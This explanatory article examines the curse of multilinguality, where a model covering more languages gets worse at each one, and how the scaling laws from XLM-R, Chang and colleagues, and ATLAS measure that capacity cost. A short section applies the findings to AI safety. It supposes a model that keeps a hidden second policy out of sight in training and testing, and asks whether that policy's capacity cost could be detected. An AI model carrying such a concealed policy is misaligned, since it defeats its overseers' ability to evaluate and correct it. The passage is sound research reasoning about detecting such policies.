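# The curse of multilinguality and the capacity cost of a second policy

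## What is the curse of multilinguality?

The curse of multilinguality is the tendency of a language model of fixed size to get worse at each of its languages as developers train it on more of them. A network trained on a hundred languages will often handle French less well than an equally large network trained on seven. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the effect in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, about three years after builders of translation systems began running into it. Languages with little written text usually improve at first when developers add others to the training, while languages with a great deal of text lose the most.

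### Parameters, tokens, loss and capacity

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("multilingual" might become "multi" and "lingual"). The model is then trained to predict tokens. Models such as GPT-3 predict the next token from the ones before it, while masked models predict missing tokens from the text on both sides. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024), an introductory survey, describes both kinds. The experiments that gave the curse its name used masked models.

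The network predicts tokens using its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it processes its input. After each batch of text, training shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Loss is the remaining error, which researchers measure on text the network has not seen. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits per token, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit.

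Capacity is how much a network of a given size can learn and store. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers use the number of parameters as a proxy. Most of the networks in the 2019 experiments had a few hundred million parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

### Why one network for many languages

One reason to train a single translation model on many languages was to reduce the number of models needed. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, noted that Google supported over 100 languages. Using a separate model for each direction of every pair would have required about 10,000 models, or over 200 if every translation went into or out of English. They instead trained one network on multiple language pairs, with a marker at the start of each input to indicate the target language. With twelve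 language pairs, a single network of 255 million parameters replaced twelve networks with a total of about 3 billion, and it needed roughly a twelfth of the training time. Its translation scores were 5.6% lower on average. Johnson and colleagues called such comparisons somewhat unfair to the shared network, because putting N pairs in one model reduces the parameters available to each pair by a factor of N.

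Training on several languages could also improve quality. One translation network trained on Portuguese paired with English and English paired with Spanish could produce passable Spanish from Portuguese without any examples of that pair. The same hope applies to other tasks. For example, worked examples of question answering exist mostly in English, but a multilingual model can learn the task from those and then perform it in Swahili.

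### Transfer against interference

Positive transfer occurs when training on one language improves a model's performance in another. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, and even unrelated ones share names, numbers and facts about the world. Interference occurs when training on one language worsens performance in another, whatever the cause. One explanation is capacity dilution, in which each added language leaves the others a smaller share of the network's fixed capacity.

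A system from Google shows the two effects side by side. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, had 25 billion sentence pairs linking English to 102 other languages. The largest language had almost 2 billion pairs and the smallest about 35,000. They first trained a separate network for each direction, most of them with around 375 million parameters, and then a single network of about 400 million for all 204 directions. They scored the results in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. For translation into English:

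| Languages, by amount of text | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 37.61 | 33.85 |
| Middle 52 | 31.41 | 30.25 |
| Bottom 25 | 21.63 | 26.96 |

A network cannot make full use of hundreds of millions of parameters for a language with only 35,000 sentence pairs. Giving up some of that capacity to other languages therefore does little harm, and the network learns things about translation from their text that it could not learn from the small dataset alone. A language with 2 billion pairs gains less from sharing, because its own text already contains most of what the others could add. According to the dilution account, it also loses capacity that the network could have used for it.

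Developers can shift the loss in quality from one group of languages to another by changing how often training draws on each language. When Arivazhagan and colleagues kept the natural proportions, translation from English into the 25 smallest languages scored 6.24, compared with 11.72 for separate networks. When they drew on all languages about equally, the score for the smallest languages rose to 12.87, but the score for the 25 largest fell from 28.63 to 27.20. Both scores for the largest languages were below the 29.34 that separate networks had reached.

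Much smaller models show the same split. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) found that adding a moderate amount of text in other languages could help a low-resource language as much as adding 33% more text in that language. For some high-resource languages, adding text in other languages did as much harm as deleting over 85% of the text in the language itself.

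### The translation experiments of 2019

A few months before Arivazhagan and colleagues, Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019) measured how translation quality changes as languages are added, in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They kept the network at 473.7 million parameters and trained versions of it on 5, 25, 50, 75 and 103 languages, with each set containing the one before. They tested every version on the same eight directions, to and from English for Arabic, French, Russian and Ukrainian. The average score fell at each step, from 26.14 with 5 languages to 25.80, 25.18, 24.37 and finally 23.41 with 103.

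Aharoni and colleagues found that the gap of 2.73 points remained after the networks had stopped improving, so it did not arise just because each language appears less often in a batch and needs longer training. Although the 103-language networks did worse than the five-language ones, they still beat networks trained on a single pair by more than 2 points, averaged over ten languages, in a dataset with at most a million examples per pair.

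The average score on language pairs that the network had never seen together, such as Russian and Ukrainian, rose from 3.21 with five languages to 11.1 with fifty, then fell to 9.17 with 103. Adding languages improved transfer at first and then reduced it. Conneau and colleagues found the same pattern outside translation that year.

### The experiment that named the curse

Conneau and colleagues at Facebook AI wanted a general-purpose model of a hundred languages and needed to know how much performance they would lose by covering so many. They trained masked language models on sets of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every model had 12 layers, a width of 768 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network) and a shared vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The smallest set was English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, and every larger set included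 those seven.

Their main measure was a test of inference called *XNLI*. To build it, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 pairs of English sentences and hired translators to translate them into 14 other languages. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." Random guessing gets about a third right. In the 2019 experiment, the models learned the task from English examples and were then tested in the other languages too.

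Increasing the number of languages from 7 to 15 raised accuracy, especially in the low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100, an increase of about one seventh in wrong answers. Models trained on a larger collection of web text followed the same trend.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much of those four points is due to capacity. Training drew batches from all the languages in the set, so for a given length of training, each added language also reduced how often the network trained on English or Urdu.

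The seven-language model had already paid something. Conneau and colleagues compared it with seven single-language models of the same basic design, also trained on Wikipedia:

| Language | Single-language model (%) | Seven-language model (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 82.3 | −2.2 |
| French | 78.6 | 76.8 | −1.8 |
| German | 80.0 | 74.7 | −5.3 |
| Russian | 75.5 | 72.5 | −3.0 |
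| Chinese | 77.7 | 73.1 | −4.6 |
| Swahili | 60.1 | 60.8 | +0.7 |
| Urdu | 57.3 | 62.3 | +5.0 |

Urdu gained because its Wikipedia is tiny; a model trained only on Urdu Wikipedia did about as well on the test as one with no earlier training. The German and Chinese losses probably overstate interference, because the shared model had learned the inference task only in English. With task examples in all seven languages, its average rose from 71.8% to 76.3%, above the 73.4% of the single-language models. The English row doesn't have this problem, and it shows a loss of about two points.

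If dilution is the cause, a bigger network should help. Conneau and colleagues therefore widened the network as they added languages, from a width of 768 for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. With the extra width, the 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged behind.

A formula in the paper's appendix gives the number of parameters as roughly 4LH² + 2LHF + VH, for L layers of width H, an inner width F and a vocabulary of V tokens. If the depth stayed at 12 layers and the inner width at four times H, as in the basic design, the three networks had about 200, 277 and 364 million parameters. The network for thirty languages thus matched the one for seven with less than 40% more parameters, although it covered more than four times as many languages, so the number of parameters needed did not grow in proportion to the number of languages.

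Conneau and colleagues attribute the shortfall at 100 languages to the vocabulary, which they had held at 150,000 tokens throughout. That averages about 21,000 tokens per language for seven languages and 1,500 for a hundred. Text in a language with few tokens is split into small fragments, which carry less meaning and make longer sequences. Another of their experiments lends this explanation some support. When they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters constant, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The vocabulary clearly matters, though this does not establish that a larger one would have closed the remaining gap with the seven-language model.

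The final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. On GLUE, a set of English tests, it averaged 91.8, against 92.8 for RoBERTa, a comparable English-only model with 355 million parameters. Handling a hundred languages lowered XLM-R's English score by one point, and its larger size helped keep the loss that small.

Results from later, larger models suggest that the curse is mainly a problem for small networks. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow, and Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, saw no significant curse at 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. The curse still appears in small models. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process text as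 images, performance fell as languages were added, even though each language kept the same amount of training data, and a larger network recovered the loss.

### Why the measurements matter beyond translation

A network can store policies as well as languages. A policy is a rule in the model's weights that determines what it does in each situation. Some people who study AI safety worry that a model could have two policies, one that it shows and a hidden one that it follows only under certain conditions and that does not appear in training or testing. If every new competence takes capacity from the rest, a hidden policy should make the model measurably worse at something, and training that rewards performance would tend to remove it. But if a large network can learn dozens of extra languages with almost no loss in performance, a second policy might have almost no effect on performance either.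 The language experiments are among the few that have measured this kind of competition for capacity. None of them involved a hidden policy, so applying their results to one is an extrapolation, and how far it holds depends on how much a policy resembles a language.

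## How much does adding languages cost when everything else is held fixed?

In the 2019 experiments, adding languages also took training time, and sometimes vocabulary, away from the earlier ones. Researchers want to measure the multilingual penalty, which is how much worse a model does in a language than a model of the same size trained only on that language. To isolate it, they have to hold the text and vocabulary for that language constant. Two large studies have done so, and both expressed the penalty as an amount of text.

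### Why losses are hard to compare

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, its loss is 4 bits. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each piece a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits per token, although the model predicts the word equally well in both cases. Developers who add languages usually build a new vocabulary to cover them, and that alone can raise or lower the loss.

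The amount of text matters too. In an experiment with fixed total data of 100 billion tokens, a French model can train on 100 billion tokens of French, while a model that divides the total equally among ten languages gets only 10 billion. The multilingual model would probably do worse at French even with unlimited capacity. In an experiment with fixed per-language data, the model still gets 100 billion tokens of French, and text in other languages is added to that. Foroutan and colleagues, who gave English the same 40 billion tokens in every run, concluded that the division of text among languages matters more than the number of languages, which is one of several rival explanations of the curse.

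Some languages and kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so a loss of 3 bits on Finnish news and 3 bits on English web pages doesn't show that a model is equally good at both. The safest comparison is between two models on the same text.

### Ten thousand small models

Chang and colleagues designed their 2023 study, published at the EMNLP conference in 2024, around that kind of comparison. They gathered text in 252 languages from 29 language families and trained 1,989 single-language models in three sizes. For each language, they trained models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens where enough text was available. The number of languages with enough text fell from all 252 at 1 million tokens to 28 at 1 billion. They then trained 8,454 multilingual models, each on one target language and ten added languages, and measured performance on the target language.

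The target language kept its own tokenizer throughout, with a vocabulary of up to 32,000 tokens. Doing this for all 252 languages in one model would have required a vocabulary of about 8 million tokens, and roughly a billion parameters just to represent it. So each model did this for only one language, and the ten added languages shared a second vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The second vocabulary raised the three model sizes from 4.6, 11.6 and 29.5 million parameters to about 8.7, 19.8 and 45.8 million, but the layers that process the text stayed the same size.

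Adding languages also didn't reduce training on the target language. A single-language model with a billion tokens was trained on them twice, and one with a million was trained on them twenty times. The corresponding multilingual model was trained on the target text the same number of times, and once on another 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens drawn equally from the ten added languages. With a billion tokens of each kind, this lengthened training from 125,000 steps to 187,500.

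These models were tiny even for their time. Training all of them took less than 1/1,500 of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### From a loss to an amount of text

Chang and colleagues converted each multilingual model's loss into the amount of target-language text that a single-language model of the same size would need to reach the same loss.

The researchers tested every model on 500,000 unseen tokens of its target language. From each model's result, they subtracted the result of a baseline, the smallest single-language model trained on a million tokens. This removes much of the difference in difficulty between languages. The resulting score is in bits, and a score of 1 means that, on average, the model gives the correct token twice the probability that the baseline does.

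Next they fitted a curve to the scores of the single-language models, separately for each language and model size:

score = c − a·x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens, so it is 6 for a million and 9 for a billion, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The curve rises and gradually flattens because each tenfold increase in text helps less than the one before.

The last step was to use the curve in reverse, to find how many tokens of single-language training would give the multilingual model's score. Suppose a multilingual model has trained on a billion tokens of Polish, and its score matches the Polish curve at x = 8.57. Since 10^8.57 is about 370 million, the model is as good at Polish as a single-language model trained on 370 million tokens. Adding the other languages has hurt its Polish as much as deleting 63% of the Polish text would have.

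The conversion also makes models of different sizes comparable. Doubling the probability of the correct token is probably harder for a larger model, so the same improvement in bits may be equivalent to more text for a large model than for a small one.

To check the method, Chang and colleagues left some single-language models out of the fit and estimated from their scores how much text they had been trained on. The estimates were typically off by a factor of about two in either direction. The test was demanding because it required extrapolating the curve at least tenfold, further than the main results do. But 85 of the languages had only enough text for a single point on the curve, and for those the method uses the shape of a typical language's curve. The percentages are therefore rough. The direction of the effects is more certain, because the statistical tests for models of the same size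 compared the scores in bits and didn't use the curves.

### Gains for small languages, losses for large ones

For languages with a million tokens of text, adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages improved the largest models by the same amount as adding 33% more text in the target language. With ten dissimilar languages, the gain was equivalent to 22% more text, and in the smallest models even the best gain was equivalent to only 12%. Adding 10 million foreign tokens made almost no difference, and adding a billion helped no more than adding 100 million. Even in the best case, 100 million foreign tokens helped only as much as 330,000 tokens in the target language, a ratio of about 300 to one.

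Chang and colleagues measured the similarity of two languages by averaging their similarity in grammar, geographical closeness and overlap in vocabulary. By this measure, the languages most similar to English are Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and German. Grammar mattered most. In the largest models, with 100 million added tokens, grammatical similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in the results, and including the other two factors raised this only to 26.4%, so the benefit doesn't seem to come mainly from shared words.

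Some of the gain may come from reduced memorization rather than from learning from other languages. A model trained on the same million tokens twenty times starts to memorize them, and mixing in other text could reduce that. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) separates this effect from the new abilities that a second language can teach. In its experiments, mixing English into a limited amount of Arabic text improved models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters more than adjusting the training settings did.

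As the target language's own text increased, the gains turned into losses. With 10 million tokens of target text, adding a billion foreign tokens hurt all but the largest models. With 100 million or a billion, it hurt models of every size. At a billion, the harm was equivalent to losing 63% of the target text for the largest models and 88% for the smallest. The target language had lost neither text nor vocabulary, so neither can explain the harm. Chang and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity, mainly because the larger models were harmed less.

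Chang and colleagues found that similar languages hurt high-resource targets slightly more than dissimilar ones did, although similar languages had helped low-resource targets more. This held in all 12 combinations of model size and data that they tried, and it was statistically significant in seven. If the harm came only from the capacity that new material takes up, similar languages should do less harm, because a model trained on Spanish has less left to learn about Portuguese than about Thai. Chang and colleagues called the result surprising and offered no explanation.

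They also expected that a network would have to be impractically large to hold tens of high-resource languages without a penalty. Later experiments on models with billions of parameters suggest that this was too pessimistic.

### Scoring languages in pairs

In the *ATLAS* study, Longpre and colleagues used models about 40 times as large and asked how much longer a model takes to learn a language if it learns one other language at the same time.

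They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. Then they trained a second model of the same size on an equal mixture of the target language and another language, the source, until it reached the same loss on the target. Both models used the same vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. If d is the number of tokens the single-language model read, and T the total number the bilingual model needed, the bilingual transfer score is

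score = −(T − 2d)/d = 2 − T/d

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens in total as the single-language model. Half of those tokens are in the target language, so both models needed the same amount of target text, and the source language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score indicates transfer, and a negative one indicates interference.

At a score of −0.4, the bilingual model needed 2.4 times as many tokens as the single-language model instead of twice as many, or about 101 billion instead of 84 billion. Half of those, about 50 billion, were in the target language, which is 20% more than the 42 billion the single-language model needed. At a score of +0.5, the bilingual model needed 25% less target-language text than the single-language model.

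The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Learning a second language at the same time took about 12% more target text in the first case and about 20% more in the second. Pairs from the same language family also scored better.

A score of −0.4 almost certainly stands for 2.4 times the tokens, even though Longpre and colleagues describe the scores they plot as "normalized". The only scaling they describe for the scores is the one already in the formula. They standardize some other quantities, which they use to estimate missing scores, but if they had standardized the plotted scores too, those would average zero, and the averages for both groups of pairs are well below that.

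### One language can pay for both

An average hides how unevenly the cost falls. Kudugunta (2026), in *Fixing the Foundation*, a dissertation by one of the study's authors, prints the individual scores. These are some of the pairs that the group measured directly:

| Languages A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| German and English | +0.2 | 0.0 |
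| Russian and English | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| English and Chinese | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Vietnamese and Japanese | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Vietnamese and Chinese | −1.6 | 0.0 |

When a model learns Vietnamese and Chinese together, it needs 80% more Chinese text than it would for Chinese alone, and no more Vietnamese. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions is −0.11, so how much one language helps another is almost no use for predicting the reverse. But when two languages share both a script and a family, their scores are usually similar in both directions.

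The measured part of the matrix covers nine languages, or 72 scores, with an average of about −0.25. Most of that penalty comes from Chinese and Japanese, which average about −0.9 as targets. The other seven languages average about −0.06, which is close to no penalty. So for most of the languages that Longpre and colleagues tested directly, a 2-billion-parameter model could learn a second language with almost no harm to the first. Dividing a fixed capacity equally between languages would not by itself explain such uneven results.

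### Measured and estimated scores

The full matrix covers 38 languages, which makes 1,406 scores for pairs of different languages. Longpre and colleagues measured only a small part of them, a number they give as 80 in one place and 90 in another. They trained models on all 45 pairs of ten languages, which would yield 90 scores, but the published matrix leaves out one of the ten, Hindi, leaving 72. About 95% of the matrix is therefore estimated.

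To make the estimates, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the bilingual scores from these changes. Its predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in scores among measured pairs left out of its training.

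That is a good result, but all of those pairs came from the same ten languages, each with a fairly large amount of text. It is much weaker evidence about Urdu or Pashto, for which the matrix shows heavy interference with every other language. If accurate, those scores would conflict with the gains that Chang and colleagues found for low-resource languages. A random forest also can't predict scores outside the range it learned from, so the matrix could not show a penalty worse than the worst one measured. Developers who look up a low-resource language in MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026), the public data file of the scores, are relying on these estimates.

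The means by script rest mostly on estimates as well. The asymmetry is on firmer ground, since it is plain in the measured pairs.

### Putting the two studies on one scale

Both studies compare how much target-language text a shared model and a single-language model need to reach the same loss, so their results can go in one table. For example, if a shared model trained on a billion tokens of the target language matches a single-language model trained on 370 million, it needed 2.7 times as much text.

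| Study and target language | Parameters | Added text | Target text needed, relative to learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, 1 million tokens | 45.8 million | 100 million tokens, ten similar languages | 0.75 times |
| Chang and colleagues, 1 billion tokens | 8.7 million | 1 billion tokens, ten languages | 8.3 times |
| Chang and colleagues, 1 billion tokens | 45.8 million | 1 billion tokens, ten languages | 2.7 times |
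| Longpre and colleagues, different scripts | 2 billion | an equal amount of one language | 1.20 times |
| Longpre and colleagues, same script | 2 billion | an equal amount of one language | 1.12 times |

The smallest models with a penalty needed about eight times as much target text, and the largest needed only 12% to 20% more, but the rows differ in more than model size, since Chang and colleagues added ten languages and Longpre and colleagues added one. For larger sets of languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a separate law, under which doubling the number of languages requires 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the text. The scores also improve with larger models and get worse with longer training. The decline with training agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that other languages help most when a model has been trained on little text in the target language.

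Both measures also capture only the net effect of transfer and interference, which partly cancel out. Spanish and Portuguese might compete for capacity as much as any other pair, and the model might still do better on both because learning one helps so much with the other. A small penalty between two languages therefore doesn't show that storing the second one takes little capacity. This matters for a hidden policy because it might take up capacity without helping the model with its other work.

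## How does the penalty change with model size?

The multilingual penalty shrinks as models grow. Chang and colleagues saw this in their experiments, but they tested only three sizes, the largest with 45.8 million parameters, so their results are a poor guide to models a thousand times larger. In another part of the *ATLAS* study, Longpre and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. They varied model size and the number of languages together, then fitted a formula for how much larger a model must be to handle more languages.

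### The capacity experiment

Longpre and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes, from 9 million to 8.5 billion parameters, on twelve mixtures of between 4 and 50 languages. Of the four mixtures with four languages each, one combined related languages (German, Spanish, French and Portuguese) and another combined languages from four different families (Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese). The larger mixtures added languages with less and less text, and the one with 50 included Yoruba, Welsh, Guarani and Samoan. Models trained on a single language served as baselines.

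Every language in a mixture got the same number of tokens. In a run with 50 languages and 25 billion tokens, English and Samoan would each get 500 million. To compare languages fairly, Longpre and colleagues used a version of the loss that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

Longpre and colleagues first compared each multilingual model with a single-language model of the same size, trained on the same total number of tokens. Loss rose steadily with the number of languages. The increase was smaller in larger models and in models trained on more text, and adding parameters reduced it more than adding tokens did. But because the total data was fixed, much of the increase could come from each language having less text. They therefore fitted a law with separate terms for the effects of limited capacity and of less text per language.

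### The fitted law

The law is

loss = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in each language, so the total is K × D. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. The first, the capacity term, falls as the network gets larger, and the second, the data term, falls as each language gets more text. The fitted constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they fall.

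The exponents φ and ψ describe the effect of adding languages. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, and the formula reduces to a standard law for single-language models. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore multiplies the capacity term by 2^0.11, or about 1.08, and this increase represents interference. It also multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.04), or about 0.97. This decrease represents positive transfer, meaning that the same amount of French text is slightly more useful when the model also learns other languages.

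Under strict capacity dilution, K languages would divide the network equally and share nothing, so each would have N/K parameters. The capacity term would then be A·K^α/N^α, and φ would equal α, about 0.45. The measured φ is only about a quarter of that.

The law accounted for at least 87% of the variation in loss, and separate fits for eight languages gave similar exponents. However, it distinguishes interference from transfer only by how the loss changes with the number of parameters and the amount of text, so the capacity term includes any harm that shrinks in larger networks, whatever mechanism causes it.

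### Keeping the loss constant

Suppose a developer wants to increase the number of languages from K to rK without making the model worse at any of them. One way is to keep both terms of the reducible loss where they were. If N′ is the new number of parameters, the capacity term stays the same when

(rK)^φ/N′^α = K^φ/N^α

which gives N′ = r^(φ/α)·N. In the same way, the data term stays the same when the tokens per language change by a factor of r^(ψ/β). There are now r times as many languages, so the total number of tokens changes by a factor of r^(1+ψ/β).

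Other combinations of parameters and text would give the same loss, but this one needs the least training compute if the original model was compute-optimal, meaning that it reached its loss with as little compute as possible. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens. At a compute-optimal point, a 1% increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so trading one for the other gains nothing. Restoring both terms to their old values preserves that balance.

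Multiplying the two factors gives the growth in compute, r^(1+φ/α+ψ/β), which Longpre and colleagues estimate at r^0.97. In their example, a model with four times as many languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens in total to keep the same loss, so each language has 32% less text than before.

The figures already given for doubling the number of languages, 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens, come from a post by Longpre and colleagues on Google's research blog. Multiplying them gives about 1.96 times the compute, a figure that isn't in the post. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in ten languages, would need about 2.4 billion parameters and 166 billion tokens to cover twenty. Each language would get 8.3 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

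The alternative is to train a second model for the ten new languages, which doubles both the total compute and the total parameters. By this law, the shared model needs only about 2% less compute than the two models combined, but about 41% fewer parameters.

A developer may not be able to choose the combination that uses the least compute. The next table shows three ways to double the number of languages at constant loss, starting from a compute-optimal model. The first row gives the published figures and the compute calculated from them. The other two rows are calculated from the law with α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 0.15, which are inferred from the published example.

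| What the developer increases | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and text | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 0.83 times | 1.96 times |
| Text only | unchanged | 1.98 times | 0.99 times | 1.98 times |
| Parameters only | 2.15 times | unchanged | 0.50 times | 2.15 times |

In the second row, the new languages add about as much text as the old ones have, and the same network covers both sets at the same loss. Training on more text can therefore let a network cover more languages without growing, at least when each language starts with a compute-optimal amount of text.

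### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

The law can also estimate the penalty when the network stays the same size, given how the reducible loss divides between the capacity and data terms. At a compute-optimal point, α times the capacity term equals β times the data term. With α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 0.15, the capacity term makes up about a quarter of the reducible loss and the data term about three quarters.

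If the amount of data per language stays fixed, doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%. Since the data term is three times as large, the two changes almost cancel, and the reducible loss changes by well under 1%. Going from one language to 50 would raise the loss by only about 2%. Similarly, when Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, performance in the other languages hardly changed.

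With fixed total data, doubling the number of languages also halves the text for each one, which multiplies the data term by 2^(β+ψ), or about 1.08. Both terms now rise by about 8%, and so does the reducible loss. Total loss rises by a smaller percentage, because most of a good model's loss can be irreducible. For a model with a loss of 3 bits per token, of which 2 are irreducible, an 8% rise in the remaining bit would bring the loss to 3.08.

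The near-zero penalty with fixed per-language data holds only when the capacity term makes up about a quarter of the reducible loss. If its share is larger, adding languages does net harm, and if its share is smaller, adding languages helps. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models cost less to run. The extra text shrinks the data term, so the capacity term makes up most of the reducible loss. If its share were 90%, doubling the number of languages would raise the reducible loss by about 7%, even with the same amount of text per language.

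This dependence on the starting point would also explain why other languages did more harm once a model had trained on more text in the target language, both in the small models and in the experiments on pairs of languages. By then the capacity term made up a larger share of the reducible loss.

### Does the penalty disappear in a large enough network?

How the penalty changes with model size depends on the unit used to measure it. Measured in loss, the penalty becomes very small in large models. Doubling the number of languages always adds about 8% to the capacity term, but the term shrinks as the model grows. With α ≈ 0.45, ten times as many parameters reduce it to about 35% of its original size, and a hundred times as many reduce it to about an eighth.

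The penalty, measured in parameters, stays proportional to model size. Under the law, a model needs 18% more parameters to keep its capacity term constant when the number of languages doubles, whether it starts with 100 million parameters or 8 billion. If the model doesn't grow, its capacity term rises to that of a model with about 15% fewer parameters and the original number of languages. The 15% reduction matters less in a large model because each additional parameter lowers the loss by less.

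The law also predicts that if the amount of text per language stays fixed while the model grows, the penalty will eventually turn into a gain. The capacity term makes up a shrinking share of the reducible loss, and once that share falls below about a quarter, transfer outweighs interference.

Longpre and colleagues trained some of their language pairs in networks of different sizes. Languages that interfered strongly in small networks, such as English and Chinese, interfered much less in larger ones, and their scores moved towards zero. Pairs that already helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, gained modestly. The difference between pairs that helped each other and pairs that interfered appeared early in training and stayed about the same, so size seems to have mattered more than the length of training.

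### How reliable are the exponents?

Longpre and colleagues don't report α and β for this law, so the values used here are calculated from the rounded figures they give for φ, ψ and the parameter and token multipliers. Allowing for the rounding, α is between about 0.43 and 0.49 and β is between about 0.13 and 0.17, which puts the rise with fixed total data between about 7% and 9%.

The uncertainty in the fit itself is probably larger. The study also fits scaling laws to individual languages, and for English the exponent on parameters is 0.41, 0.63 or 0.16, depending on the vocabulary and the other languages in the training text. The third fit comes from a mixture of 420 languages and has an irreducible loss of 0.00, compared with 0.67 and 0.83 in the other two. Training on other languages can't make English text perfectly predictable, so 0.00 can't be the true irreducible loss. A curve with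 a low irreducible loss and a small exponent can match the same measurements as one with a high irreducible loss and a large exponent, but the two diverge when extended to bigger models.

The exponents for individual languages also differ from those of the capacity law in their ratio. For each language, the exponent on parameters equals the exponent on text, so a compute-optimal developer should increase parameters and text in proportion. In the capacity law, α is about three times β, so the best number of tokens per language would grow with roughly the cube of the parameters. This is hard to believe over a wide range of sizes, and it casts doubt on the estimate that the capacity term makes up a quarter of the reducible loss, and hence on the near-zero penalty with fixed per-language data. If the two terms were equal, the same doubling would raise the reducible loss by 2.6%, which is still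 small. The rise with fixed total data is more reliable, because both terms increase by about the same percentage and their relative size hardly matters.

One test suggests that laws of this kind extend somewhat beyond the model sizes used to fit them. Another law in the study describes the training mixture by the number of tokens from particular languages instead of the number of languages. Longpre and colleagues fitted it without some model sizes, including the largest, and it still explained 89% of the variation in loss among the omitted models.

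The number K is also a crude description of a set of languages. The law gives German, Spanish, French and Portuguese the same penalty as Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. The mixtures with many languages contain more low-resource ones, and the law doesn't account for repeated text. Swahili has about 770 million tokens in the dataset, so a 50-language run starts to repeat Swahili once it passes 38.5 billion total tokens.

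Commercial training data is rarely split evenly across languages. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were in languages other than English. A law fitted to equal shares can't predict how much such a model loses in English, because it would give a language with a thousandth of the text the same weight as English.

### A hundred languages in 10 billion parameters

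Earlier work had already suggested that a larger network could make up for covering more languages. XLM-R, the model of a hundred languages that Conneau and colleagues built in 2019, scored about a point below an English-only model on English tests. Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, enlarged it and trained the new versions on the same collection of text. The averages are for five English tests from the GLUE collection:

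| Model | Languages | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 355 million | 92.9 |
| XLM-R | 100 | 550 million | 91.9 |
| XLM-R XL | 100 | 3.5 billion | 93.0 |
| XLM-R XXL | 100 | 10.7 billion | 93.2 |

Both larger models beat RoBERTa on four of the five tests and scored slightly lower on the fifth, which involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They were trained on only 0.5 trillion tokens, counting repetitions, compared with 6 trillion for the original XLM-R.

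The experiment gives only a rough range for the extra capacity needed. To match RoBERTa's English scores while covering 99 more languages, 1.5 times the parameters were too few and ten times were enough. The *ATLAS* law, extended to a hundred languages, gives 3.1 times, which falls within that range. The agreement is loose, since the law concerns loss and assumes equal amounts of text in every language, while XLM-R's text was uneven. The experiment also doesn't measure the multilingual penalty, because RoBERTa is a tenth of the size of the smaller new model. Goyal and colleagues say that an English-only model as large as theirs might do better.

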